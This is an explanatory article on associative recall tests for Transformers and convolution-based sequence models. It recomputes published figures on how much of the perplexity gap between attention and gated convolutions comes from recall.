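# Associative recall as a test of Transformers, and what convolution adds to attention

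## Background: attention, convolution and perplexity

Associative recall is a small test for sequence models. The model is given a list of pairs, then the first half of one pair again, and must produce the second half. Researchers use the test mostly to compare Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all large language models, with designs that need less computation because they replace some or all of the Transformer's attention with convolution or recurrence. They also use it to support a stronger claim, that adding convolution to a Transformer extends what the network can represent. Understanding both uses requires some background, starting with what a language model computes.

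### Next-token prediction and perplexity

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that gives every possible next word a probability, based on the words so far. In their example, after "so long and thanks for" the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Language models actually predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary.

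Each token enters the model as an embedding, a learned list of $d$ numbers. A context of $N$ tokens becomes a table with $N$ rows and $d$ columns, which passes through a stack of layers. In each Transformer layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a small feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. Both add their result to the vector instead of replacing it, so in the upper layers a token's vector can contain a lot of information about other tokens as well as its own. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector into one score per vocabulary item, and the scores become probabilities.

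*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) considers a Transformer with no layers. Such a model cannot move information between tokens, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow the current one. To use earlier context, a model needs a part that mixes tokens. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) calls this part the sequence mixer, and it is the part that rival architectures change.

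Training adjusts the model's parameters, meaning all its learned numbers, to lower a loss. For a single prediction the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Averaged over a text of $T$ predictions, this is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(\text{correct token}_t), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

Suppose a model gives the three correct tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average is 1.39, so the perplexity is $e^{1.39}$, or 4. A model that assigned equal probability to four tokens at every step, one of them correct, would have the same perplexity. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. A Transformer with 125 million parameters that Arora and colleagues trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text,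 had a loss of 2.40, or a perplexity of about 11.

Much of the research on recall concerns the perplexity gap, the difference in perplexity between two architectures trained on the same data. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the change in loss behind a one-point gap depends on the starting perplexity. Going from 12 to 11 lowers the loss by 0.09, while going from 4 to 3 lowers it by 0.29. Jurafsky and Martin also warn that perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so it is comparable only between models that split text the same way.

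### One attention head

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights. For the token at position $i$, with vector $x_i$, a head starts by multiplying the vector by three learned matrices:

$$q_i = x_i W^Q, \qquad k_i = x_i W^K, \qquad v_i = x_i W^V.$$

These are the token's query vector, key vector and value vector. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain them as three roles. The query vector represents the token as the one now doing the comparing, the key vector represents it as a candidate for comparison, and the value vector is what it contributes if the comparison goes well. (The recall task has keys, values and queries of its own, which are tokens and not vectors.)

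Next the head scores every candidate $j$ by the dot product of $q_i$ with $k_j$, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. It divides by the square root of $d_k$, the length of the key vectors, to keep the numbers manageable. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j.$$

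With three candidates and scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and the output is a blend of the three value vectors. With scores of 10, 0 and 0, the first candidate gets more than 0.999 of the weight, and the head in effect copies that candidate's value vector. The same mechanism can therefore average values or look one up, depending on the size of the scores.

A model that predicts text from left to right also needs a causal mask. The mask sets $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity whenever $j$ comes after $i$, which makes the weight zero. Without the mask, the model could use the next token during training instead of predicting it.

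In the formula, each key, value and query vector comes from a single row of the table. *Test-time regression* (2025), a paper on sequence models as associative memories, describes this as the historical way of constructing them. This matters a great deal for recall because, in the first layer, a row holds one token and perhaps its position, but nothing about the token next to it.

### Where attention gets word order from

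The formula for the scores contains no term for distance. Take three tokens, A, B and C, with no mask and no information about position. The output at C is

$$\frac{e^{s_{CA}}v_A + e^{s_{CB}}v_B + e^{s_{CC}}v_C}{e^{s_{CA}} + e^{s_{CB}} + e^{s_{CC}}},$$

and every score in it depends on two embeddings and nothing else. Now reorder the tokens as B, A, C. The same terms appear in a different order and the sums do not change. C's neighbour was B before and is A now, yet the output at C is identical.

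*Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) has the general proof, which takes a few lines. Let $X$ be the table of token vectors and $P$ a matrix that shuffles its rows. Shuffling the input turns the tables of query, key and value vectors into $PQ$, $PK$ and $PV$, so the score matrix $QK^\top$ becomes $PQK^\top P^\top$. Softmax works row by row, which lets the shuffles pass outside it, and $P^\top P$ is the identity, so

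$$P\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)P^\top P V = P\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

Permuting the input rows permutes the output rows in the same way and leaves them otherwise unchanged, a property called permutation equivariance. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) argues by induction that adding layers does not remove this property, because each layer preserves it.

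The causal mask breaks the symmetry, since the second token draws on two tokens and the fifth on five. *Transformer Dissection* (2019) proved this, and also reported that removing position information from the masked attention of a translation model lowered its score only from 34.71 to 34.49. But in a single layer the mask doesn't help the last token, which still receives a sum over everything before it, regardless of order. Consistent with this, *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (2025) finds that causal Transformers need explicit position information when they have only one layer, but not when they have several.

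*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) describes one way a deeper model can get position from a causal mask. The text starts with a special marker, and a first-layer head weights all visible tokens equally. At position $i$, counting the marker as position 1, the marker's share of the average is $1/i$. This number identifies the position, and the second layer can use it in its attention scores.

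Most Transformers use a positional encoding, an explicit signal of where each token stands, rather than relying on the mask for this information. The simplest kind is a learned vector for each position, which the model adds to the token embedding. Jurafsky and Martin point out that training texts contain many examples of early positions and few of late ones, so the late vectors may be poor. The original Transformer instead used fixed sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. Other schemes encode relative distance directly in the attention scores. Rotary encoding, common in current language models, rotates each query and key vector by an angle that grows with position, so that position affects their dot product only through the distance between the two tokens. Any of these encodings lets a head favour the previous token, but only if training sets its weights to do so.

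### Convolution and the delay filter

A convolution has nearness built in. It replaces each token's vector with a weighted sum of that vector and the ones just before it. For a filter $F$ with $W$ weights, the causal version in Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Convolution Augmented Transformer*, is

$$y_i = \sum_{j=0}^{W-1} F_j\, x_{i-j} = F_0 x_i + F_1 x_{i-1} + \dots + F_{W-1}x_{i-W+1},$$

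where vectors from before the start of the text count as zero. "Causal" again means that nothing comes from later tokens.

The case that matters most for recall is the delay filter $[0\;\;1]$, with $F_0 = 0$ and $F_1 = 1$. To keep the arithmetic short, let each token's vector be a single number, and let the three tokens be 5, 7 and 2:

- $y_0 = 0 \times 5 + 1 \times 0 = 0$
- $y_1 = 0 \times 7 + 1 \times 5 = 5$
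- $y_2 = 0 \times 2 + 1 \times 7 = 7$

The sequence 5, 7, 2 has become 0, 5, 7, so each position now holds the previous position's value. A filter of $[0.5\;\;0.5]$ would instead give 2.5, 6 and 4.5, the average of each token and the one before it. A short convolution has a filter a few tokens wide, like these, while a long convolution has one that spans the whole context or a large block of it. Designs also differ in how many filters they learn. The simplest layer of Li and colleagues applies one filter per head to all $d$ numbers in a vector, while Arora and colleagues' convolution has separate weights for each number.

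Convolution and attention differ in how they set their weights. Training fixes the filter $F$, which then gives the token three steps back the same weight in every text, whatever that token is. Attention computes its weights from the tokens in each text. Convolution therefore takes account of position but cannot search by content. Attention can search by content, but it needs added positional information to take account of position.

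### Cheaper layers, and what they might lose

Alternatives to attention may also use gating or recurrence. Gating multiplies a sequence, number by number, with a transformed copy of the layer's input, so that the content of one token can scale what arrives from another. A gated convolution combines convolution with gating and uses no attention. A recurrent model reads the tokens in order and updates a fixed-size memory after each one. In the simplest case, this memory is a single vector (Farhadi and Pratt, *Attention and Transformers*, University of Washington lecture, 2026).

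These designs are appealing because they need less computation than attention. Attention compares every token with every other, so its computation grows as $N^2 d$ for a context of $N$ tokens. A long convolution computed term by term would need as much, but the fast Fourier transform, a standard algorithm for converting a signal into frequencies, reduces this to $Nd\log N$. A short convolution needs $W$ multiplications for each number in the table, and a recurrent model does one update per token, so the computation for both grows in proportion to $N$.

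These differences grow with the length of the text. When the context grows 64-fold, from 2,048 tokens to 131,072, the number of comparisons in attention rises 4,096-fold, the work of a long convolution about 99-fold, and that of a short convolution or a recurrent model 64-fold. To generate text efficiently, a Transformer also keeps the key and value vectors of every earlier token, so its memory use grows with the text, whereas a recurrent model's memory stays the same size.

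That saving limits what a model can do, because a memory of fixed size can distinguish only a limited number of histories and a filter with fixed weights cannot search for a particular word. Arora and colleagues note that purely convolutional models match or beat attention in some areas, including vision and audio, but trail it by a large margin on language, and that gating has closed much of that gap. The remaining gap is hard to judge from perplexity alone, because perplexity averages over every token. A replacement could match attention on most tokens but fail on the few whose prediction depends on finding something said hundreds of tokens earlier, and the average would hardly change. Anyone who wants to replace attention with something more efficient therefore needs a test that specifically measures the ability to find earlier information.

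## The associative recall task and its variants

The associative recall test uses random symbols, so grammar and world knowledge don't help, and a model can answer only by going back to one earlier place in the sequence.

### The basic task

Li and colleagues define the task on sequences of tokens $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_{L-1}$ whose last token has occurred exactly once before, at position $i$, so that $x_i = x_{L-1}$. A model solves the task if it outputs $x_{i+1}$ for every such sequence. The earlier occurrence $x_i$ is the key, the token after it is the value, and the last token is the query.

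In the sequence A 4 B 3 C 6 B, the last token is at position 6, counting from zero. The only other B is at position 2, so the answer is the token at position 3, which is also a 3. To answer correctly, a model has to find the earlier B and then move one place to the right.

The definition does not require a list of pairs, and any text whose last token occurred once before would qualify. But researchers nearly always use pairs and draw a new random pairing for each sequence. B may be paired with 3 in one sequence and with 9 in the next, so a model cannot memorize the answers in training and has to learn the procedure for finding them.

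### From associative memories to architecture design

Arora and colleagues trace the idea behind the test to Willshaw's work in 1969 and Hopfield's in 1982, when researchers influenced by psychological models of memory built networks that could retrieve a stored pattern from a cue.

The test goes back to *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves et al., 2014), which attached a neural network to a memory it could read from and write to. Graves and colleagues wanted a task with indirection, in which one piece of data points to another. The network received a list of two to six items of 18 random bits each, then one of those items again, and had to output the item that had followed it. This version has no separate keys and values, since an item in the middle of the list is both the value of the item before it and the key to the item after it. The new network reached near-zero error within about 30,000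 training sequences, while an LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, had not done so after a million.

Graves and colleagues also worked out how their network solved the task. At the end of each item, it wrote a compressed summary of the item to memory. When the query arrived, it computed the same kind of summary for the query, found the location of the matching summary, and read from the next location.

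*Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (Ba, Hinton and colleagues, 2016) uses the format of letters and digits. Its networks read strings such as "c9k8j3f1??c", for which the answer is 9. The paper tests "fast weights", a second set of weights that changes while the network reads and so holds temporary memories. With 20 recurrent units, an LSTM gave the wrong digit 61% of the time and the network with fast weights 1.8%. With 50 units the LSTM's error rate fell to 1.9%, and with 100 units neither network made any errors. An LSTM can therefore learn this task, and the small one failed because it had too little memory or used it badly.

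Researchers began using associative recall to design models in 2022. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why state space models, a family of recurrent models, did worse than attention on language. On recall sequences of 20 tokens drawn from 10 symbols, two existing state space models scored 86% and 78%, compared with 100% for attention and 25% for random guessing. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models were bad at remembering what came after a particular event and at comparing tokens across the sequence. They designed a layer called H3 to do both, and it scored 99.8%. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) used the task in much the same way to develop a gated convolution called Hyena, with up to 40 symbols and sequences of up to 131,072 tokens.

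Researchers still use the simple forms of the task. *Continuous Memory Machines* (Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) tests a new recurrent network on a version of the 2014 task. *CogScale* (Bendi-Ouis, de Coudenhove and Hinaut, 2026) recommends running a set of low-compute tests, including recall of three to eight pairs, before training a new design on large amounts of text.

### How much a model has to remember

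Suppose a sequence contains $n$ pairs, and each value is equally likely to be any of $V$ symbols. For a given set of keys there are $V^n$ ways to fill in the values. The model does not know which key will come back, so its memory has to distinguish all of them, which takes

$$\log_2 V^n = n \log_2 V \text{ bits}.$$

In A 4 B 3 C 6, with ten possible digits, the three values have 1,000 possible combinations, which take about 10 bits to store. With 64 pairs and 8,192 possible values, each value takes $\log_2 8192 = 13$ bits, and all 64 take $64 \times 13 = 832$ bits. A single answer uses only 13 of these bits, but the other 819 must also be stored because any key could be queried, so the total doesn't depend on how many queries follow.

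The 832 bits are a minimum. A model needs more if it also records which keys occurred or must detect when a query has no match. Just 26 numbers at 32-bit precision could hold 832 bits, but trained networks store information much less densely.

Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, turns the count around to get a limit for models with a fixed-size memory. A memory of $S$ bits can recall, with error rate $\varepsilon$, at most

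$$n^* \le \frac{S}{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 V - 1}$$

pairs, however long the sequence. In Zhou's example, a two-layer state space model has 65,536 bits of memory and a vocabulary of 32 symbols, and the limit comes to 18,724 pairs. Zhou points out that this is far more than such models manage in practice. It is also more than the task can supply, because 32 symbols give at most 32 different keys, and the values for 32 keys take only 160 bits.

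A small vocabulary therefore limits how much a model must remember, however long the sequence is. The longest Hyena tests had 131,072 tokens but only 30 symbols, so a model never had to store more than $30 \times 4.9$, or about 147, bits of pairings. Poli and colleagues note that long prompts with few symbols repeat each pair many times, so a model that can look further back effectively sees more data.

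### Many queries and a large vocabulary

Even within this small range, the number of symbols greatly affected accuracy. Poli and colleagues report the following results on sequences of 2,048 tokens.

| Model | 10 symbols | 20 symbols | 30 symbols | 40 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H3 | 92% | 60% | 13% | 10% |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 92% | 82% |
| Hyena | 100% | 100% | 98% | 85% |

H3 would have scored close to the Transformer on a test with 10 symbols, and Hyena still scored slightly higher than the Transformer with 40. Hyena's weakness began to show when *Laughing Hyena Distillery* (2023) tested it with 60 symbols on sequences of 64,000 tokens. It scored 65%, while a version with several heads scored 98%.

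Arora and colleagues found that gated convolutions were much worse than attention at recall on real text, although the same designs had passed the usual tests. They identified three ways those tests differed from real text. Each sequence had only one query, the query was always in the same place, and the vocabulary had fewer than 50 symbols, less than the width of the model (the number $d$ of entries in each token's vector). Real text requires several recalls at unpredictable places, with a vocabulary much larger than the width.

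Their replacement is multi-query associative recall, or MQAR. For every position $i$ in the sequence, the model must check whether the token there also appears at an earlier position $j$ and, if so, output the token at $j+1$. Their example starts with the pairs A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2, followed by the queries A, C, F, E and B, for which the answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. If each query is followed by a slot for its answer, the distances from query to key are 10, 8, 8, 8 and 16 tokens. Li and colleagues add a rule that the model must output a special token when there is no match.

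The changes make the task harder in different ways. With fewer symbols than the width, a model can give each symbol its own coordinate, so that no two interfere. At a width of 64, only 64 directions can be at right angles to one another, so with 8,192 symbols the model has to distinguish overlapping vectors. Having many queries doesn't increase the number of bits a model must store, but the same weights must retrieve information from many distances within one sequence, which is difficult for a filter whose weights are fixed in advance.

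Arora and colleagues tested models on MQAR with 8,192 symbols and sequences of 64 to 512 tokens. Two-layer attention models with a width of 64 solved the task at every length, while two-layer gated convolutions got above 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the sequence length. Because MQAR changes the vocabulary, the number of queries and their positions together, this result does not show how much each change contributes to the gap. Based on the Hyena figures, vocabulary alone seems to account for a good part of it.

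Later tests are larger. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) uses vocabularies of 1,000 to 50,000 symbols and contexts of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, with one pair for every four tokens. At the top of both ranges, storing the values alone takes about 15,600 bits.

### Longer keys, repeated keys and noise

Other variants change what counts as a match. Li and colleagues define N-gram recall as finding the earlier place where the last $N$ tokens occurred together and returning the token that followed them. With $N = 1$ this is ordinary recall. For $N = 2$ they give the example a b 2 b a q a a 4, with the query b a and the answer q. The final "a" alone doesn't determine the answer, because "a" has already occurred four times, followed by b, q, a and 4. Only the second of those occurrences comes right after a "b", so the model has to combine neighbouring tokens into one cue before it can search.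 Predicting text often requires this. The word "the" alone gives almost no information about the next word, but "The Lord of the" strongly suggests "Rings".

The induction heads task allows a key to occur several times and asks for the token after its most recent occurrence. Formally, the position of the key is

$$i = \max\{\,j < L-1 : x_j = x_{L-1}\,\}.$$

In this variant, a key can occur more than once, and the answer is the value that followed its most recent earlier occurrence. For A 4 B 3 A 7 B 5 A, the answer is 7, not 4. Both earlier As match the final A in content, so the model also needs to know which is nearer. If each key occurs only once, the task is the same as ordinary recall. This variant is named after the induction head, an attention head that finds where the current token occurred before and copies the token that followed it.

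Authors use the name "induction heads" for several different tasks, so a score means little unless one knows which task was used. In Fu and colleagues' version, the sequence contains one special symbol, which appears again at the end, and the model returns whatever came after it the first time. The cue is the same in every sequence, so the model only has to remember one token. In *CogScale*, the second half of the sequence repeats the first half, and the model predicts each next token of the repeat.

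Selective copying has no query. The sequence mixes signal tokens with noise tokens, and after a marker the model must output all the signal tokens in their original order. If n is noise, then a n n c n k should produce a c k. The model doesn't have to match tokens with each other, but it has to decide whether to keep each one. The gaps between signal tokens also vary, so a filter that looks back a fixed number of places will land on noise. Li and colleagues also define a version in which the model outputs each distinct signal token only once.

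### Copying, stored facts and needles in haystacks

Verbatim copying needs a simpler kind of memory access than associative recall. In the copy task of Graves and colleagues, a network read up to 20 random vectors and then reproduced them all. It learned to write the vectors to successive locations, return to the start and read them in the same order. This works without comparing items, whereas recall requires finding a location that only the content of the query can identify. Copying can still be demanding because the model has to retain the whole sequence.

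Recall from context also differs from recall of facts learned in training. Asked when George Washington was born, a language model answers 1732 because training stored that association in its weights. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) study this ability with a synthetic task in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*. A subject token and a relation token, such as a country and "capital", appear among noise tokens, and the model must give the answer for that combination. The answer never appears in the prompt and is the same in every sequence. They prove that a one-layer Transformer can store a number of facts roughly proportional to its number of parameters. In associative recall, the pairings change with every sequence, so the limit is how much the model can hold or look up while processing the sequence. A prompt can make the two kinds of recall conflict, for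 example by describing a novel in which Washington is born in 1840 and then asking for his birth year in the novel.

Needle-in-a-haystack tests are more closely related to associative recall. The tester hides a sentence in a long document and asks about it at the end. Zhou models such tests with a version of associative recall that puts random filler tokens between the pairs. Because the filler may contain one of the keys, a marker before each real pair distinguishes it from the filler. Needle-in-a-haystack tests differ from ordinary recall tests mainly in how much the model must remember. One hidden fact with 8,192 possible answers takes 13 bits to store, and a model with a small memory can pass if it recognizes the odd sentence as worth keeping. A long list of equally plausible facts is harder. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* tested pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7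 billion parameters on lists of facts in ordinary language, and their accuracy fell as the lists grew.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

Definitions of the task differ on what a model should do when a key has occurred twice with different values, as in A 4 B 3 A 7 A. The strict definition excludes this sequence. The MQAR definition requires only an earlier match, so both 4 and 7 satisfy it. Under the induction heads rule, the answer is 7. An attention head that scores the two As equally returns an equally weighted blend of the information at their positions. In real text there may be no single right answer. After a passage about both Tim Rice and Tim Cook, a good language model that reads "Tim" should divide its probability between the surnames, based on the rest of the sentence.

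A value may also be some distance from its key. Arora and colleagues illustrate recall with a song lyric, in which "Hakuna Matata" means "no worries for the rest of your days". When the text later reaches "Hakuna Matata means no", the next word should be "worries". The key here is just the word "no", and "worries" is its value because it came directly after "no" in the lyric. If the later text were "Hakuna Matata promises a life free of", "worries" would still be a sensible guess given what the phrase means, but the strict rule gives "your", the word that followed "of" in the lyric. Associative Treecall, a later variant, addresses this by linking keys and values through a tree structure instead of adjacency.

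Finally, the query may be a paraphrase of the key. If a text pairs "doctor" with a name and later asks about the "physician", the two tokens differ, so they don't match under the definition. Arora and colleagues call such cases fuzzy recall and leave them out of their measurements. In one of their examples, a writer who cannot afford an iPhone buys an Android phone and says it was much "cheaper", a word that depends on the earlier remark about the budget but doesn't repeat it. Attention compares vectors, not token numbers, so a model that has learned similar vectors for "doctor" and "physician" might well find the right place. A test made of random symbols cannot show whether it does, because the symbols have no synonyms.

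## How much of the perplexity gap is due to recall

Tests with random symbols show whether a model can recall, but not how much recall matters in ordinary text. Arora and colleagues tried to measure that, and their best-known result is that recall accounts for 82% of the perplexity gap between attention and gated convolutions.

The 82% is a share of the perplexity gap between architectures trained on the same text. Recall accounts for very little of any one model's total perplexity. The figure also doesn't show that recall explains in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from its prompt. The evidence on that comes from other experiments and is weaker for large models than for small ones.

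### Finding recall in ordinary text

No one knows exactly which tokens of a web page require recall, so Arora and colleagues used a simple rule. They call a token an AR hit if it completes a pair of neighbouring tokens that has already appeared in the same context and at most 1,250 times in the training data. In an article about Tim Rice, the second "Rice" is an AR hit if "Tim Rice" is rare enough in the training data. The limit excludes pairs such as "of the", which a model can complete from what it learned in training. By this rule, 6.4% of the tokens in the validation text were AR hits.

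Because tokens can be pieces of words, some AR hits fall inside names. In one passage, a bistro called Maison Bergey is mentioned again after more than 700 tokens. An attention model with 350 million parameters predicted the pieces of "Bergey" correctly, while an RWKV model of the same size got them wrong. In an article about the video game SubSpace, Hyena and attention both completed the name when its last mention was close, but only attention did so when it was more than 1,000 tokens back. But most AR hits in the Pile come within 100 tokens of the earlier pair, with a long tail of hits that come much later.

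Arora and colleagues trained 17 models. Fifteen of them cover five architectures at three sizes, from about 70 million to 360 million parameters. They trained each of these on 10 billion tokens of the Pile, in the same order. The architectures were attention with rotary encoding, a long convolution without gating, H3, Hyena, and RWKV, which is usually described as a recurrent model but they analyse as a gated convolution. They trained the other two, an attention model and a Hyena with 1.4 billion parameters each, on 50 billion tokens.

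### Recomputing the share

A model's loss is an average over tokens, so it splits exactly into a part from AR hits and a part from all other tokens. If $p$ is the proportion of AR hits, the gap in loss between a rival model and attention is

$$\Delta L = p\,\Delta L_{\text{AR}} + (1-p)\,\Delta L_{\text{other}},$$

where the two terms on the right contain the differences in average loss on AR hits and on other tokens. Arora and colleagues define the share due to recall as

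$$\text{share} = \min\left(\frac{p\,\Delta L_{\text{AR}}}{\Delta L},\; 1\right).$$

This is the fraction of the gap that would close if the rival matched attention on AR hits and changed nowhere else.

For example, the Hyena model with 158 million parameters had a loss of 1.61 on AR hits and 2.45 overall, while the attention model with 125 million had 0.77 and 2.40. The AR hits contribute $0.064 \times 0.84 = 0.054$ to the difference in overall loss, which is more than the whole gap of 0.05. This can happen because Hyena did slightly better than attention on the other tokens, with a perplexity of 12.28 against 12.45. The formula caps the result at 100%.

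The next table repeats the calculation for every gated convolution at the three smaller sizes, using the published perplexities and no cap. Sizes are in millions of parameters.

| Model | Size | Attention's size | Gap in loss | Share if $p$ = 6.4% | Share if $p$ = 7.0% | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H3 | 72 | 73 | 0.195 | 58% | 63% | 63.2% |
| Hyena | 72 | 73 | 0.152 | 55% | 60% | 60.8% |
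| RWKV | 72 | 73 | 0.215 | 53% | 58% | 57.9% |
| H3 | 168 | 125 | 0.091 | 80% | 88% | 88.4% |
| Hyena | 158 | 125 | 0.052 | 103% | 113% | 100% |
| RWKV | 169 | 125 | 0.056 | 112% | 122% | 100% |
| H3 | 357 | 360 | 0.095 | 60% | 65% | 65.8% |
| Hyena | 358 | 360 | 0.065 | 65% | 71% | 98.2% |
| RWKV | 351 | 360 | 0.036 | 116% | 126% | 100% |

The published shares fit a proportion of 7.0% better than the stated 6.4%. The perplexities also support 7.0%, since in nearly every row the two partial losses average to the overall loss at that weight. The discrepancy is larger for Hyena with 358 million parameters, where the published inputs give a share of at most 71%, not 98.2%. The perplexities in that row are also slightly inconsistent at 7.0%, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.

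### Recall tokens make up little of the perplexity

By the same numbers, AR hits make up only a small part of a model's total loss. They contribute $0.064 \times 0.77 = 0.049$ out of 2.40, or about 2%, for the attention model with 125 million parameters, and about 4% for the Hyena of similar size.

AR hits account for an even smaller share of the loss than of the tokens because they are easy for attention. Their loss of 0.77 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.46 for the correct token, compared with 0.08 on other tokens. Most of the loss comes from tokens that the earlier text doesn't determine, such as the first word of a new sentence.

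Recall is valuable even though AR hits contribute little to the attention model's loss. Their contribution is small partly because the model recalls well. The long convolution without gating had a loss of 3.24 on AR hits. If the attention model did as badly there and stayed the same elsewhere, its overall loss would rise by 0.16 and its perplexity from 11.0 to 12.9. That is a substantial drop in quality, similar in size to many of the gaps between architectures. But perfect recall would remove very little of the model's present loss.

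### What the 82% averages over

Arora and colleagues do not list the models behind the 82%. It is almost certainly the average over H3, Hyena and RWKV at the three smaller sizes, since the nine published shares in the table have a mean of 81.6%. That average must exclude the long convolution, whose shares are 40% to 44%, and the 1.4-billion-parameter Hyena. With the recomputed shares, capped at 100%, the average is 75% for a proportion of 6.4% and 78% for 7.0%.

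An earlier workshop version, *Measuring and Improving Recall in Convolutional Language Models* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023), put the share at 76%. It covered 14 models and did not include H3, but its shares for Hyena and RWKV are the same as in the later paper. The simple mean of those six shares would be 86%. Dividing the six models' total recall gap by their total overall gap gives 75% to 76%, depending on rounding. If the 76% was calculated this way, the rise to 82% came from a change in averaging and not from stronger evidence, because the same calculation with H3 included gives 73%. Arora and colleagues kept 82% in the version published at a conference in 2024.

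Differences in model size affect the share due to recall more than the method of averaging does. In the middle group, the gated convolutions had 26% to 35% more parameters than the attention model, which helped them on ordinary tokens and so raised the share due to recall. Among the models with about 72 million parameters, attention had a perplexity of 14.76 on ordinary tokens and the three gated convolutions had 15.74 to 16.26, although Arora and colleagues write that there is no gap on these tokens. Over the six comparisons at nearly equal size, the recomputed shares average about 70%.

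A model with a higher share can still have better recall. RWKV with 351 million parameters had a perplexity of 3.82 on AR hits and a share of 100%, while the smallest H3 had a perplexity of 13.86 and a share of 63%. This RWKV's share is high because it matched attention on all other tokens. The long convolution had the worst recall, but its share is low because it was worse on the other tokens too.

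### Does the gap persist in larger models?

Arora and colleagues found that an attention model with about 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41 on AR hits, while a Hyena with 1.4 billion had 3.43. The Hyena was about 20 times as large and was trained on five times as much text. Making a gated convolution bigger does improve its recall, since the smallest Hyena had a perplexity of 9.00, but it is a very inefficient way to do so.

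The larger Hyena also weakens the headline result. Its overall perplexity was 9.65, compared with 8.19 for the attention model of the same size, and AR hits explained only 40.3% of that gap. The perplexities imply that about 11% of tokens counted as AR hits in this comparison. If the figure were 6.4%, AR hits would explain just 23% of the gap. On the other tokens, Hyena had a perplexity of 11.01 and attention 9.86. So in the only comparison above 360 million parameters, most of the gap came from something other than recall as the rule defines it. One pair of models cannot establish a trend, but this result gives no reason to expect AR hits to explain 82% of the gap at larger sizes.

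Arora and colleagues could not count rare pairs for RWKV and Llama 2, two public models with 7 billion parameters, because they did not have the training data. Instead, they tested both models on artificial sequences of 1,024 tokens containing 16 to 256 pairs. RWKV got worse as the number of pairs grew, and Llama 2 did not. This suggests that the weakness in recall persists at that size, but the test does not measure how much of the gap on real text it explains.

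### Adding attention only where tokens repeat

The share locates the gap but doesn't show what would close it. To test this, Arora and colleagues replaced three layers of BaseConv, a minimal gated convolution, with attention layers. In one version, attention operated at every position. In another, it operated only where the current token had already appeared in the sequence, and the layer's output was zero elsewhere. A control applied attention at randomly chosen positions, and a further version learned where to apply it, with a limit of 256 positions per text at the larger size.

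| Model | Overall, small | AR hits, small | Overall, large | AR hits, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 11.01 | 2.16 | 9.44 | 1.98 |
| BaseConv | 12.90 | 8.68 | 11.01 | 5.98 |
| + attention at random tokens | 12.13 | 5.33 | 12.94 | 6.17 |
| + attention at repeated tokens | 11.06 | 2.70 | 9.54 | 2.35 |
| + attention at learned positions | 11.06 | 3.20 | 9.59 | 2.61 |
| + attention everywhere | 9.57 | 2.01 | 8.59 | 1.95 |

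All figures are perplexities. The small models have 162 to 168 million parameters, except the attention model, which has 125 million. The large models have 351 to 365 million. Attention at repeated tokens closed 97% of the overall perplexity gap at the small size and 94% at the large size. At the large size, it also closed 85% of the gap in loss on AR hits.

This is better evidence than the share, because it comes from an experiment in which changing the model closed the gap. It shows that a gated convolution needs very little attention to close the gap, provided the attention is in the right places. But the control, which put attention at random tokens, is less convincing than it looks. At the small size, it closed about a third of the gap in loss on AR hits. At the large size, it made the model worse than plain BaseConv, and worse overall than the small version of the same design. A bigger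 model trained on the same data should not do worse, so that run may have gone wrong.

At the small size, only about half of the improvement from the extra attention came from AR hits, and at the large size somewhat less than half. The rest came from tokens that the rule does not count as recall. One likely reason is that the paper's formula selects every token that has occurred before, which in a long text covers most tokens, since commas and words like "the" recur constantly. Attention at those positions could help with common pairs, longer phrases and paraphrases as well as with rare names. (The appendix describes a narrower selection, by repeated pairs.) The experiment therefore supports the view that gated convolutions lack a way to look things up by content, but it does not show that exact recall of rare pairs is all they lack.

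The version with attention everywhere in three layers did better than attention alone at both sizes, by 0.85 points at the large size with slightly fewer parameters. Its perplexity on AR hits was almost the same as attention's, so its advantage lay in other tokens. Another of the hybrids separates recall from overall quality even more clearly. A Hyena with added attention over a window of 256 tokens had an overall perplexity of 10.65, better than attention's 11.01, although it was still worse on AR hits, at 3.42 against 2.16. (It had 159 million parameters, the attention model 125 million.)

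### What the rule catches and misses

All of these numbers depend on the rule for AR hits, which makes errors in both directions. It counts some tokens that need no recall, since grammar or the topic may make the second half of a repeated rare pair easy to guess. It also misses paraphrases, and common pairs for which context still matters. A pair such as "Tim Cook" may occur more than 1,250 times in training, yet a model still needs the context of an article about Apple to predict that "Tim" is followed by "Cook" rather than "Rice".

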